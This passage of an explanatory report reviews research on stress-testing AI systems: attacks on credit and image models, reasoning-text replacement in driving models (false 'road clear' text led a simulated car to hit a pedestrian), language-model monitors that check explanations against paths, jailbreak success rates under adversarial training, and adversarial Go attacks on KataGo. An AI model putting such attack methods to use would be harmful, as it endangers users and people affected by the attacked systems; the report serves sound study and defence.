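| Accuracy after the attack | 59.4% | 61.6% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Rank correlation | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Language model's rating | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Explanation-stability index | 0.90 | 0.68 |

AUC fell almost twice as far in the turbulent group, and the explanations changed more. Baviskar concludes that models are more fragile in turbulent markets and suggests that a falling index could warn lenders before predictions fail. The calm group is strong evidence against using the index that way. Its explanations stayed stable, with an index of 0.90, well above the 0.75 at which Baviskar would start closer monitoring. But the model's decisions became much worse, and it was wrong about four loans in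 ten.

Even the main finding is doubtful. In the turbulent group, accuracy fell slightly less and expected losses rose by a smaller percentage. An AUC of 1.0000 is also implausibly good for real loans. Baviskar attributes it to chosen features that easily separate good loans from bad ones, but it probably means some input reveals the outcome, such as a payment record from after the default. For comparison, Ankura's loan model caught only 12% of defaults on ordinary data.

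Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The study reports that flagging the riskiest 10% of the calm group's loans missed 2.9% of defaults before the attack. But 17.4% of the group's loans defaulted, so flagging 10% would miss at least 42% of defaults even if every flagged loan defaulted.

The attack may also have been weak. Baviskar estimated the gradient by changing each feature by 0.0001, but the models were sets of decision trees, whose output changes only in steps. A change that small usually doesn't affect the output, so the estimated gradient is often zero, as it was when rounding blocked the attack on the disease model.

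### Whether robust models have clearer attributions

In adversarial training, developers attack a model during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. Several researchers have noticed that models trained this way have cleaner gradient maps, with a few bright areas instead of scattered specks.

A linear model shows why this might happen. Since the worst attack within a limit ε shifts its score in proportion to the sum of the weights' sizes, training against that attack penalises the sum, and a penalty of this kind tends to push weak weights to exactly zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a related result for networks with two layers. They analyse a training objective closely related to adversarial training. As the data and the network grow without limit and ε shrinks to zero at a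 suitable rate, training selects, from the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises

average of (|∂f/∂x₁| + |∂f/∂x₂| + …) + α · complexity of f,

where α sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours gradients that are zero for most pixels. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, though Lunk and colleagues also found smaller and sparser gradients in experiments.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of adversarial training on three image datasets. Each cell in the table gives the result for ordinary training, then for adversarial training. Concentration is the Gini index of the gradient map, which is 0 if every pixel has the same score and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of the total score. Instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the model's output.

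| | Clothing (FMNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Larger photographs (ImageNette) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 89.9%, 79.9% | 90.9%, 80.5% | 96.3%, 70.8% |
| Accuracy under attack | 9.5%, 67.7% | 4.8%, 54.3% | 1.6%, 12.2% |
| Concentration | 0.54, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.68 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Instability | 11.03, 13.12 | 2.33, 2.55 | 2.74, 2.88 |

The maps became more concentrated, though only slightly for the larger photographs, and more stable when the researchers added noise to the picture. But they became less stable relative to changes in the output, so a map could change noticeably while the model's answer and scores hardly changed. The models' accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell by 10 to 26 percentage points.

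Bhusal and colleagues added a step that slightly blurs the network's intermediate results. This lowered instability on clothing (to 11.77) and larger photographs (to 2.77) but hardly changed it on small photographs (2.54). Instability remained higher than with ordinary training on all three sets. In a study, 65 participants found the resulting maps more sufficient and trustworthy. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but it doesn't show whether they lead to better decisions.

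An explanation can be unstable and still be faithful to the model. Suppose a model's output is |x|, the size of x without its sign. The output is the same at x = −0.01 and x = 0.01, but the gradient is −1 at the first point and 1 at the second, and both gradients are correct. Bhusal and colleagues show for a simple one-layer model that the change in the gradient is limited by how sharply the model's slope can change. A faithful gradient map of a sharply curved model will therefore sometimes be unstable.

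The claim that robust models have clearer attributions is partly right. A robust model's attribution map is simpler because the model has become sensitive to fewer pixels. But the map describes a model that is different from the original and less accurate, so a hospital couldn't train a robust copy of its classifier and use the copy's maps to explain the original.

### Replacing the reasoning in a driving model

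Written reasoning is easier to read than a heat map, which also makes it easier to trust without good reason. Some medical models have justified correct answers with features that were not in the image. Driving models are useful for testing written reasoning because testers can measure whether the planned path changes when the text does.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models use camera images to produce a driving path and a short explanation, such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead". *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the company built the training data. Each example links one driving decision to its causes and leaves out vague description and anything that happens later in the recording.

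*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested two Alpamayo models and the ORION model in a simulator. The researchers replaced each model's reasoning with other text and left the pictures unchanged. As a control, they put each model's own text through the same process, and this made no difference.

Agreement between ORION's text and its driving ranged from 74 to 100%, depending on the situation. But when the researchers inserted a text that had previously accompanied braking, ORION shortened its planned path by an average of 0.44 m over three seconds. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 m. The meaning of the text therefore did not cause the shortening. ORION's text and driving agreed because both responded to the same pictures.

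Alpamayo 1.5 gave the opposite result. Its explanations often disagreed with its driving near obstacles, partly because they still called for braking after the car had slowed to a very low speed. But the meaning of the explanations strongly affected the driving. On an empty road, a false explanation about a stopped car left the simulated car 20 m behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. An explanation calling for acceleration lengthened the planned path.

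This made the text more faithful, but it also created a danger, because a model whose reasoning guides its actions will also act on mistakes in that reasoning. When the researchers placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text that described the road as clear, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it did so in three of four. The car always stopped for a parked car blocking the lane, even with the false text, and without the false text it stopped for every obstacle.

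These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads. Both Alpamayo models had trained on real pictures, so the simulator's unfamiliar graphics may have made them rely more on text. Alpamayo 1.5 responded three to five times as strongly as the older model, Alpamayo R1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to additional training that rewarded agreement between text and action, but 1.5 also had a stronger language model and more training data.

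Another test removes the evidence that an explanation cites. If a model attributes a lane change to a fallen tree, the tester can edit the tree out of the image, and the car should then stay in its lane. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) built a set of such scenes with image-editing software. They had trained a model to keep its scene description, reasons and path consistent with each other. This model was 1.6 times as responsive to the altered scenes as a leading existing model.

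This test alone can't establish that the text is faithful. A model like ORION might also stay in its lane simply because the tree was no longer in the image. Foutter and colleagues likewise call consistency necessary but not sufficient. They also distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the action whether or not it reflects how the model chose it. They compared Alpamayo before and after additional training in 200 driving scenes. The path often improved even where the text had stayed the same or become worse.

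### Lost in Fog

A model's explanation may also change when its camera images degrade, and that change could serve as a warning. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested this at NVIDIA. They ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded driving clips, once with clean images and once with each of eight kinds of image damage, for 15,968 comparisons. They counted an explanation as changed if even one word differed.

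The planned path moved by an average of 4.1 m in the 10,525 cases where the explanation stayed the same, and 21.8 m in the 5,443 cases where it changed. The researchers then treated every changed explanation as an alarm and every movement of more than 5 m as unsafe. In the table, σ is the noise strength, and false alarms are given as a share of the cases where the path moved by 5 m or less.

| Damage | Explanation changed | Path moved more than 5 m | Unsafe cases caught | False alarms |
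|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 10 | 18.1% | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Bright light | 31.9% | 34.7% | 72.8% | 10.2% |
| Darkness | 39.0% | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 35.0% | 48.5% | 60.1% | 11.3% |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 45.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% | 18.9% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 52.7% | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% |

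Overall, the alarm caught 65% of the unsafe cases. It worked best when the damage was mild and there were few unsafe cases. Under the heaviest noise, it missed more than a third of the unsafe cases and went off for over a quarter of the harmless ones.

Across the eight kinds of damage, the share of changed explanations had a correlation of 0.99 with the average movement of the path. The correlation is this high because averaging over 1,996 clips removes the differences between scenes, and harsher damage changes more explanations and more paths. For individual cases, the correlation was only 0.53, so whether the explanation changed accounts for about 28% of the variation in how far the path moved. The connection is real but too weak for a safety system to depend on.

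The distances also sound worse than they are. A path has 64 points, one for every tenth of a second, and the researchers define the movement as the length of the whole difference between two paths:

movement = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²),

where d is the distance between the paths at each point. If the paths are 0.625 m apart at every point, the movement is 0.625 × √64 = 5 m. The threshold of 5 m therefore means a typical gap of about 0.6 m, and the averages of 21.8 m and 4.1 m mean gaps of about 2.7 m and 0.5 m.

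The paper's other figures support this reading. The clean and damaged paths were each about 2 m per point from the route the car really took, so on average they can't have been much more than 4 m apart at each point. But the movement averaged about 10 m over all cases, which is possible only if it is a sum over the points.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe a movement of 5 m as enough to carry a car across several lanes at motorway speed. But by their definition of movement, a steadily growing gap between the clean and noisy paths that produced this figure would be only about 1.1 m wide after 6.4 seconds. The gap could also lie along the road rather than across it, if the car drove slightly slower. A path that differs from the clean one isn't necessarily worse, either. Under the heaviest noise, the average error against the real route rose only from 2.00 m to 2.30 m.

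Alpamayo R1 stated its explanations with the same confidence for clean and damaged pictures, and their wording gave no hint of the damage. In one case, when the picture was damaged, an instruction to keep a distance from the car in front became an instruction to keep driving because nothing needed attention.

Producing an explanation did seem to help the driving. When the researchers cut the text off after one token, the average error rose from 2.06 m to 2.33 m. In Foutter and colleagues' terms, this suggests that the reasoning was functional, but not that it was faithful. Priyadershi and Frtunikj accept that text and path are only correlated, and that both may depend on the same damaged view of the road. The weak effect of replacing Alpamayo R1's text in the simulator is consistent with that possibility.

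Chance may account for part of the link between changes in the text and changes in the path. The model uses random numbers to choose its words and to generate its path. The researchers reset the random seed before each run, but a change in the text may still change which random numbers the model uses for the path. Running the undamaged pictures with several seeds would show how often the text and the path change together by chance.

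The alarm's main limitation is that it needs a clean copy of each damaged picture so it can compare the explanations for the two, and a car driving through fog has no clean copy. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggested comparing explanations from one moment to the next, or training a small model to predict trouble from the text alone, but had not yet tested either.

### How much the text changes, and in which scenes

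A month later, the same researchers used the same data to find the strongest noise at which Alpamayo R1's average error stayed within 15% of its level without noise (*When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026). The limit was σ = 50 for all clips together, but σ = 70, the strongest noise they tested, for passing, right turns, stop signals and junctions. They conclude that a single limit is too strict for some situations and too loose for others.

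The difference between σ = 50 and σ = 70 is less firm than it looks. For the clips sorted by situation, the average error at σ = 70 was 2.214 m, so the model missed the 2.209 m limit by half a centimetre. The evidence for a stricter limit comes from only seven clips, in which the car had to edge to the right.

The severity of failures varied more clearly. The researchers sorted the cases with changed explanations into six bands, whose average movements ranged from 5.3 m to 124.2 m. At stop signals, 11.8% of these cases fell into the two worst bands, compared with 2.9% for lane keeping. Stop signals tolerated more noise on average, but a mistake about whether to stop changes the path a lot.

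The follow-up also weakens the case that the alarm reflects a change in the explanation's meaning. Among the changed explanations, the amount of text that changed was unrelated to how far the path moved (a correlation of −0.03), and 71% kept the same type of action. *Lost in Fog* had reported that almost every change involved an action word or an object, and that harmless rephrasing was negligible. Both findings can be true if the objects changed and the actions didn't, but the follow-up describes many of the changes as paraphrases of the same decision.

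### Checking the text against the path

A monitor can work without a clean picture by comparing the model's explanation with the path it produces at the same moment. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tried this with Alpamayo 1.5 in *Drive the Thoughts*. They collected 150 explanations and their paths from a simulator built from real drives, and first judged by hand whether each explanation was reliable. Fifty were unreliable, including 43 in which the text didn't match the scene, for example by placing a car in the wrong lane.

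For 26 of the 100 reliable explanations, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of these 26 paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the other 74 (3%). A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, although most mismatches were harmless. The sample was chosen for variety, so these rates don't show how often the problems occur in ordinary driving.

An automatic monitor has to account for the road's shape, because a path that bends right may still be a move to the left if the road bends right more sharply. Yu and colleagues gave a language model the explanation, the path and the path's position relative to the lane. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor caught 21 of the 26 mismatches between explanation and path, and wrongly flagged four of the 74 matching cases. As a safety check, it flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones.

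Speed is another obstacle, since the car makes a new plan every tenth of a second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another of the judges, typically took 3.75 seconds to check one. Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities instead of writing text, took about a tenth of a second but raised 22 false alarms. With a small Qwen model as the judge, raising an alarm only after two mismatches in a row increased the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

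The monitor also depends on a reliable explanation. If neither the explanation nor the path accounts for a pedestrian, the two match and no alarm sounds. In the study, people had already removed the unreliable third of the explanations, but a car on the road would need another system to do that.

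## Testing the people who rely on the system

In many high-risk fields, the last check on an AI system is a person. A radiologist looks at the scan as well as the software's result, and a driver watches the road while the car steers. The check works only if the person notices when the system is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems that the system failed to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of both errors from aviation and similar work with non-AI automation, and evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis.

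### Measuring loss and recovery

A stress test of the people who use an AI system has three stages. They do the task alone, then with AI that works normally, and then with AI that fails in a way the tester has planned. Without the first stage, the tester can't tell whether the AI caused a wrong answer. If 40% of doctors misdiagnose a patient after bad advice, the advice may have misled them, or the case may be so hard that 40% would have got it wrong anyway. The second stage shows whether people benefit from the AI when it works, since someone who ignores it completely will not be misled by its errors but will gain nothing from it.

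Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposed a standard form for such tests. A tester has to report five elements:

- the protected function, which is the human performance at stake, such as diagnostic accuracy
- the baseline, measured before the AI fails
- the challenge, meaning the planned change in the AI's reliability
- the observation window, or how long the tester keeps measuring after the change
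- process measures, such as trust, response time or how often people accept advice, which help to explain the result.

Liu also recommends reporting how well people perform when the AI is right. Otherwise, a display that merely discourages people from using the AI would look like an improvement.

Liu demonstrates the measures on an earlier chess experiment with 100 participants. In each of 30 trials, players chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. For one group, the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% after trial 20. Let q₀ be the players' score before the drop and qₖ their score in block k afterwards. The share of the baseline that they keep in each block is pₖ = qₖ/q₀, and the two main measures are

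deepest loss D = 1 − the smallest pₖ

functional resilience FR = 1 − the average of (1 − pₖ),

where a block above the baseline counts as no loss. The players' final moves were good in 69.6% of trials 11 to 20, 20.8% of trials 21 to 25 and 32.8% of trials 26 to 30. Dividing the last two scores by the first gives 0.299 and 0.471, so D is 0.701. The losses of 0.701 and 0.529 average 0.615, so FR is 0.385. The players recovered a little in the second block, but among those with an adequate baseline, only 8.3% got back to 90% of their own earlier score. Their first choices, before they saw the AI's suggestion, showed no comparable fall.

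FR depends heavily on the baseline. Here the baseline was the score with good advice, so part of the loss comes from no longer having that advice. Suppose a player who gets 40% of moves right alone ignores every suggestion after trial 20. Their FR would be 0.40/0.696, or 0.57, even though the bad advice did no harm. With an unaided baseline, it would be 1. Liu's framework permits either baseline, so scores from tests with different baselines are not comparable.

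When wrong advice is mixed in with right advice, Liu compares people's accuracy on the cases with wrong advice before and after they see it. The table shows the results of three more studies.

| Task | Participants | Right before wrong advice | Right after it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% | −17.2 |
| Dermatology | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% | −7.1 |
| Planning trips | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% | −1.6 |

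In the trip-planning study, people did much worse on some versions of the task than on others, but most of that difference existed before they saw the advice. In the art study, participants who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). Liu's extra measure is meant to detect this trade-off.

The fifth study tested a tutorial with 249 people solving logic problems. The tutorial made self-assessments more accurate among participants who had misjudged their own ability, but it had almost no effect on how well people coped with wrong advice. Teaching people their limits may therefore leave them just as easy to mislead. Liu collected no new data and had inspected these data sets while developing the measures. The reanalysis shows that the measures are workable, but it does not yet show that a person who scores well on one test will do well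 on the next.

### Clinicians with a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised test of this kind with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each diagnosed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

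About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the X-ray regions that influenced each prediction. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so chance could explain the difference. The heat maps may have helped a little, but they clearly didn't cancel the harm.

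For patients over 80, the heat maps could reveal the bias by highlighting low bone density, which is a sign of age and has nothing to do with pneumonia. Such a map is faithful, in that it shows what the model relied on, but clinicians still followed the model. A clinician has to infer from a bright patch over a bone that the model is guessing from the patient's age, and then decide that this is a reason to reject the prediction.

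Without heat maps, the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. At those rates, overall accuracy falls below the baseline once more than about a fifth of the predictions are biased. A hospital's overall share of biased predictions might be well below that, but if the bias concerns patients over 80, it could affect nearly all the predictions for that group.

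One remedy is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and similar patients. When the AI withheld a prediction, the clinicians saw a message that it was leaving the decision to them. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI was wrong or for which the researchers' method would have hidden its prediction.

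| | Treatment decisions correct | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it wasn't one. The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A hospital wouldn't have those in advance, so a real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

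### What helps people catch errors

Other studies of heat maps have also found little benefit beyond the AI's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when heat maps were added, but the second increase was not significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations increased trust but didn't significantly improve accuracy beyond the AI's answer alone.

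Explanations can help in tasks where people can check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people AI answers that were right 60% of the time. On verbal logic questions, people who saw only the answer corrected 27.5% of the AI's errors. Those who also saw the AI's written explanation corrected 47.5% and got 72.5% of all questions right, better than the AI alone.

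Visual puzzles gave a different result. In a separate experiment with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Seeing an explanation then raised their confidence but left accuracy about the same (48.8%). The groups were small, with 20 people per condition in the logic test, but the difference between the tasks fits earlier research. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A reader can compare each step of a verbal argument with the question, but a description of a visual pattern may be as hard to check as the puzzle is to solve.

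The most favourable result among doctors comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients with no AI, with GPT-4's diagnosis alone, with a list of five possible diagnoses, or with one diagnosis and step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone.

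Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. The figure was 25.0% or 30.6% for the diagnosis alone, and 63.3% or 80.0% for the list, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The reasoning therefore seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept right answers. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, against 75%).

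Warning people about a specific case may work better than giving them a general warning. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's advice. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Errors planted in the advice for three of the six cases still lowered their scores by 14 percentage points.

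*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* then tested a remedy on 72 doctors with AI training, again with errors in half of the cases. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing how three other language models rated its advice on each case. This group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light is useful only if the other models give wrong advice a low rating. They may do so more reliably for planted errors than for natural ones, which models trained on similar data might share.

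Warnings can also lead people to reject correct advice. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists relied too much on an AI that gave no sign of its uncertainty. When the AI displayed its uncertainty, they more often rejected correctly filled prescriptions that it had advised them to accept.

*Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see the advice reduces over-reliance in some studies, but *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found no significant overall gain from delaying the advice or showing it only on request. People who asked for advice were more likely to follow it, right or wrong, probably because they were already unsure.

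### Hurried users and convincing evidence

Checking an explanation takes time, which many users don't have. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. They did half of the images under time pressure. The experts abandoned a correct estimate for wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it did make the experts rely more on the AI, and their errors were larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took more work.

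An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites medical sources. The 46 doctors first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

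In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors who saw no support for CORA's answer in the citations kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random. Doctors who were already persuaded by the answer may have judged its citations more generously, although they were told to rate the two separately. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters saw support and 65.8% when they didn't. Trusting an answer that seemed well supported was therefore usually sensible, which makes it hard to catch the cases where such an answer was wrong.

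Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that developers should never show users a model's written reasons, because text that resembles human thought encourages people to defer to it. Chanda and colleagues' results support the concern, but Cohen and colleagues' logic test counts against a complete ban. A better rule would be to show reasons that users can check in the time available, and to test whether they can do so with both right and wrong answers.

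### From simulated cases to real work

Most of these experiments used written cases, and the size of the effect depends on how the researchers set them up. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The researchers invented the AI's suggestions instead of using a working product. The suggestions were right on the first ten mammograms, which built up trust, and wrong on 12 of the other 40. When they were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

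Few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong in 30% of cases, let alone in half of them, as in the trials with planted errors. It is hard to know which way this biases the results. Frequent errors give participants more chances to become suspicious, so people at work may be less alert to rare ones. But clinicians at work can consult colleagues, order another test or look at the patient again, and they know a mistake could hurt someone. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, but it also notes that its participants had much less information than clinicians normally do.

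Error rates also depend on which decisions researchers count. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions, or 3%. But in the 48 cases where the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, they gave up the right answer 17 times, or 35%. The 3% is closer to the harm a hospital would see if CORA erred as often there, while the 35% better measures whether doctors can guard against CORA's errors.

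Some tests are more realistic than written cases. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, intensive-care doctors examined a mannequin in a simulation suite while a researcher playing the nurse asked them for prescriptions. An AI gave the doctors recommendations, some of which were unsafe. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested spoken consultations in which an AI made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient. In both studies, the participants still knew that no patient was at risk.

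A single session also can't show how people change after months of working with AI. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a study in which endoscopists became worse at detecting abnormalities without AI after using it routinely. Such a decline can raise a resilience score. Suppose doctors get 80% of cases right alone and 48% under wrong advice, so they keep 60% of their baseline accuracy. If their unaided accuracy later falls to 60% and their accuracy under wrong advice stays at 48%, they keep 80% of their baseline. The score has risen, but the doctors are no better at handling wrong advice. A hospital that repeats the test each year therefore needs to compare the raw accuracy figures as well as the ratio.

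## Whether repairs last and systems become safer

Once engineers have found a failure and traced its cause, they can repair the system, restrict its use or decide not to release it. They need to test a repair on cases or attacks that they did not use to make it. For example, a filter that cleans up a driving model's camera images needs a test with kinds of damage that its designers did not use. Rerunning the known failures is easy but not enough, because a model that has memorised 100 failing pictures will pass them all and may still fail on the next one.

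| Repair | Fresh test |
|---|---|
| Retraining on failing cases | New cases of the same kind |
| Adversarial training | New attacks aimed at the repaired model |
| Constraint from expert knowledge | Accuracy on new cases, with the constraint in place |
| Fallback | New failures, to see whether the system switches in time |
| Narrower operational design domain | Excluded conditions that arise without warning |

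### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training makes the search for the worst change part of the training itself. If θ stands for the model's weights, the developer has to solve

min over θ of the average of [max ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε].

For each batch of examples, the training program first attacks the current model by altering the examples to increase its loss, usually with projected gradient descent. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered examples, and repeats both steps thousands of times. Each attack therefore targets the model's current weaknesses instead of coming from a fixed list. With ten attack steps per batch, training needs about eleven times as many gradient calculations as usual. The attack only approximately maximizes the loss, so the finished model may still fail against a stronger attack.

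Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a diagnostic model can use two kinds of evidence. One is a single feature that is +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, but has the wrong sign in 10% of cases. The other is a set of 100 independent weak features, each averaging +0.2 for ill patients and −0.2 for healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it has the right sign 97.7% of the time.

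If an attacker can change every feature by 0.4, the mean for an ill patient moves from 0.2 to −0.2, and a model that relies on the mean is right 2.3% of the time. The same change is too small to reverse the single feature, so a model that relies on that feature alone is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. Adversarial training favours the second model, which is 7.7 points less accurate than the first when there is no attack.

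The image classifiers that Bhusal and colleagues trained this way lost 10 to 26 points on ordinary pictures and gained 11 to 58 points under attack. A bank that expects fraudsters to probe its model might accept that loss, but a hospital with no likely attacker would probably misdiagnose more patients if it used a model trained this way.

There is some evidence that training can make language models more resistant to fresh attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a model against an attacker that writes prompts to draw out harmful answers. It then ran three established attack methods directly against the finished model. These attacks adapt to the model, so they provide better evidence than a list of old prompts would. The success rate of PAIR fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, that of TAP from 48.8% to 10.0%, and that of GCG from 61.6% to 25.3%. An earlier defence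 did slightly better against GCG.

An adaptive attack also needs new settings for each defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compared 432 versions of one attack on six defences for agents that learn by trial and error. There was little overlap between the strongest 5% of versions for each defence. A tester who reuses the settings that worked best on the old system may therefore overestimate how robust the repaired one is.

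### A Go program attacked again after each repair

Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. But an earlier team trained an adversary that beat the 2022 version in 97% of games, even though amateur players can beat the adversary. The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo misjudges, and then capturing it.

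*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. Go should be an easy setting for making a program robust, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and playing well against ordinary opponents doesn't conflict with resisting attacks.

KataGo's developer made the first repair by adding hand-written examples of the trap to the program's training, starting in December 2022. For the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training the program to beat it. For the third, they replaced the program's convolutional network with a vision transformer, another type of neural network. Some people had suspected that the convolutional design caused the fault by processing groups of stones too locally.

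The table shows the share of games that the attacker won. The figure in brackets, where the researchers give one, is the number of search steps the program used per move. KataGo is already superhuman with 64 steps per move.

| Repair | Attack known before the repair | New attack on the repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 version) | – | 97% (4,096) |
| Trap examples, December 2023 version | 0% | 91% (512), 65% (4,096) |
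| More trap examples, May 2024 version | – | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Under 5% (256) | 81% (512), 42% (65,536) |
| New network design | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

The original attack had a 0% win rate against the December 2023 version, so a developer who reran only that attack would have reported complete success. Tseng and colleagues trained the same adversary further, using 8% as much computing as the defence had used, and raised its win rate to as much as 92%.

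Most of the new attacks were variations on the old trap, with a larger ring or a different arrangement of stones inside it. People find these variations no harder to handle than the original, but the program had not learned the general idea. One new kind of attack led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, after which the rule against repeating a position stopped it from recapturing.

The repairs made attacks harder. At 4,096 search steps, the original adversary had won 97% of games against the unrepaired program, but one new adversary won only 4% against the program after nine rounds of repair. At 512 steps, that new adversary won 81%. The 42% in the table comes from a different adversary, which had gone through all nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect the program completely, but in their experiment,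 finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defence.

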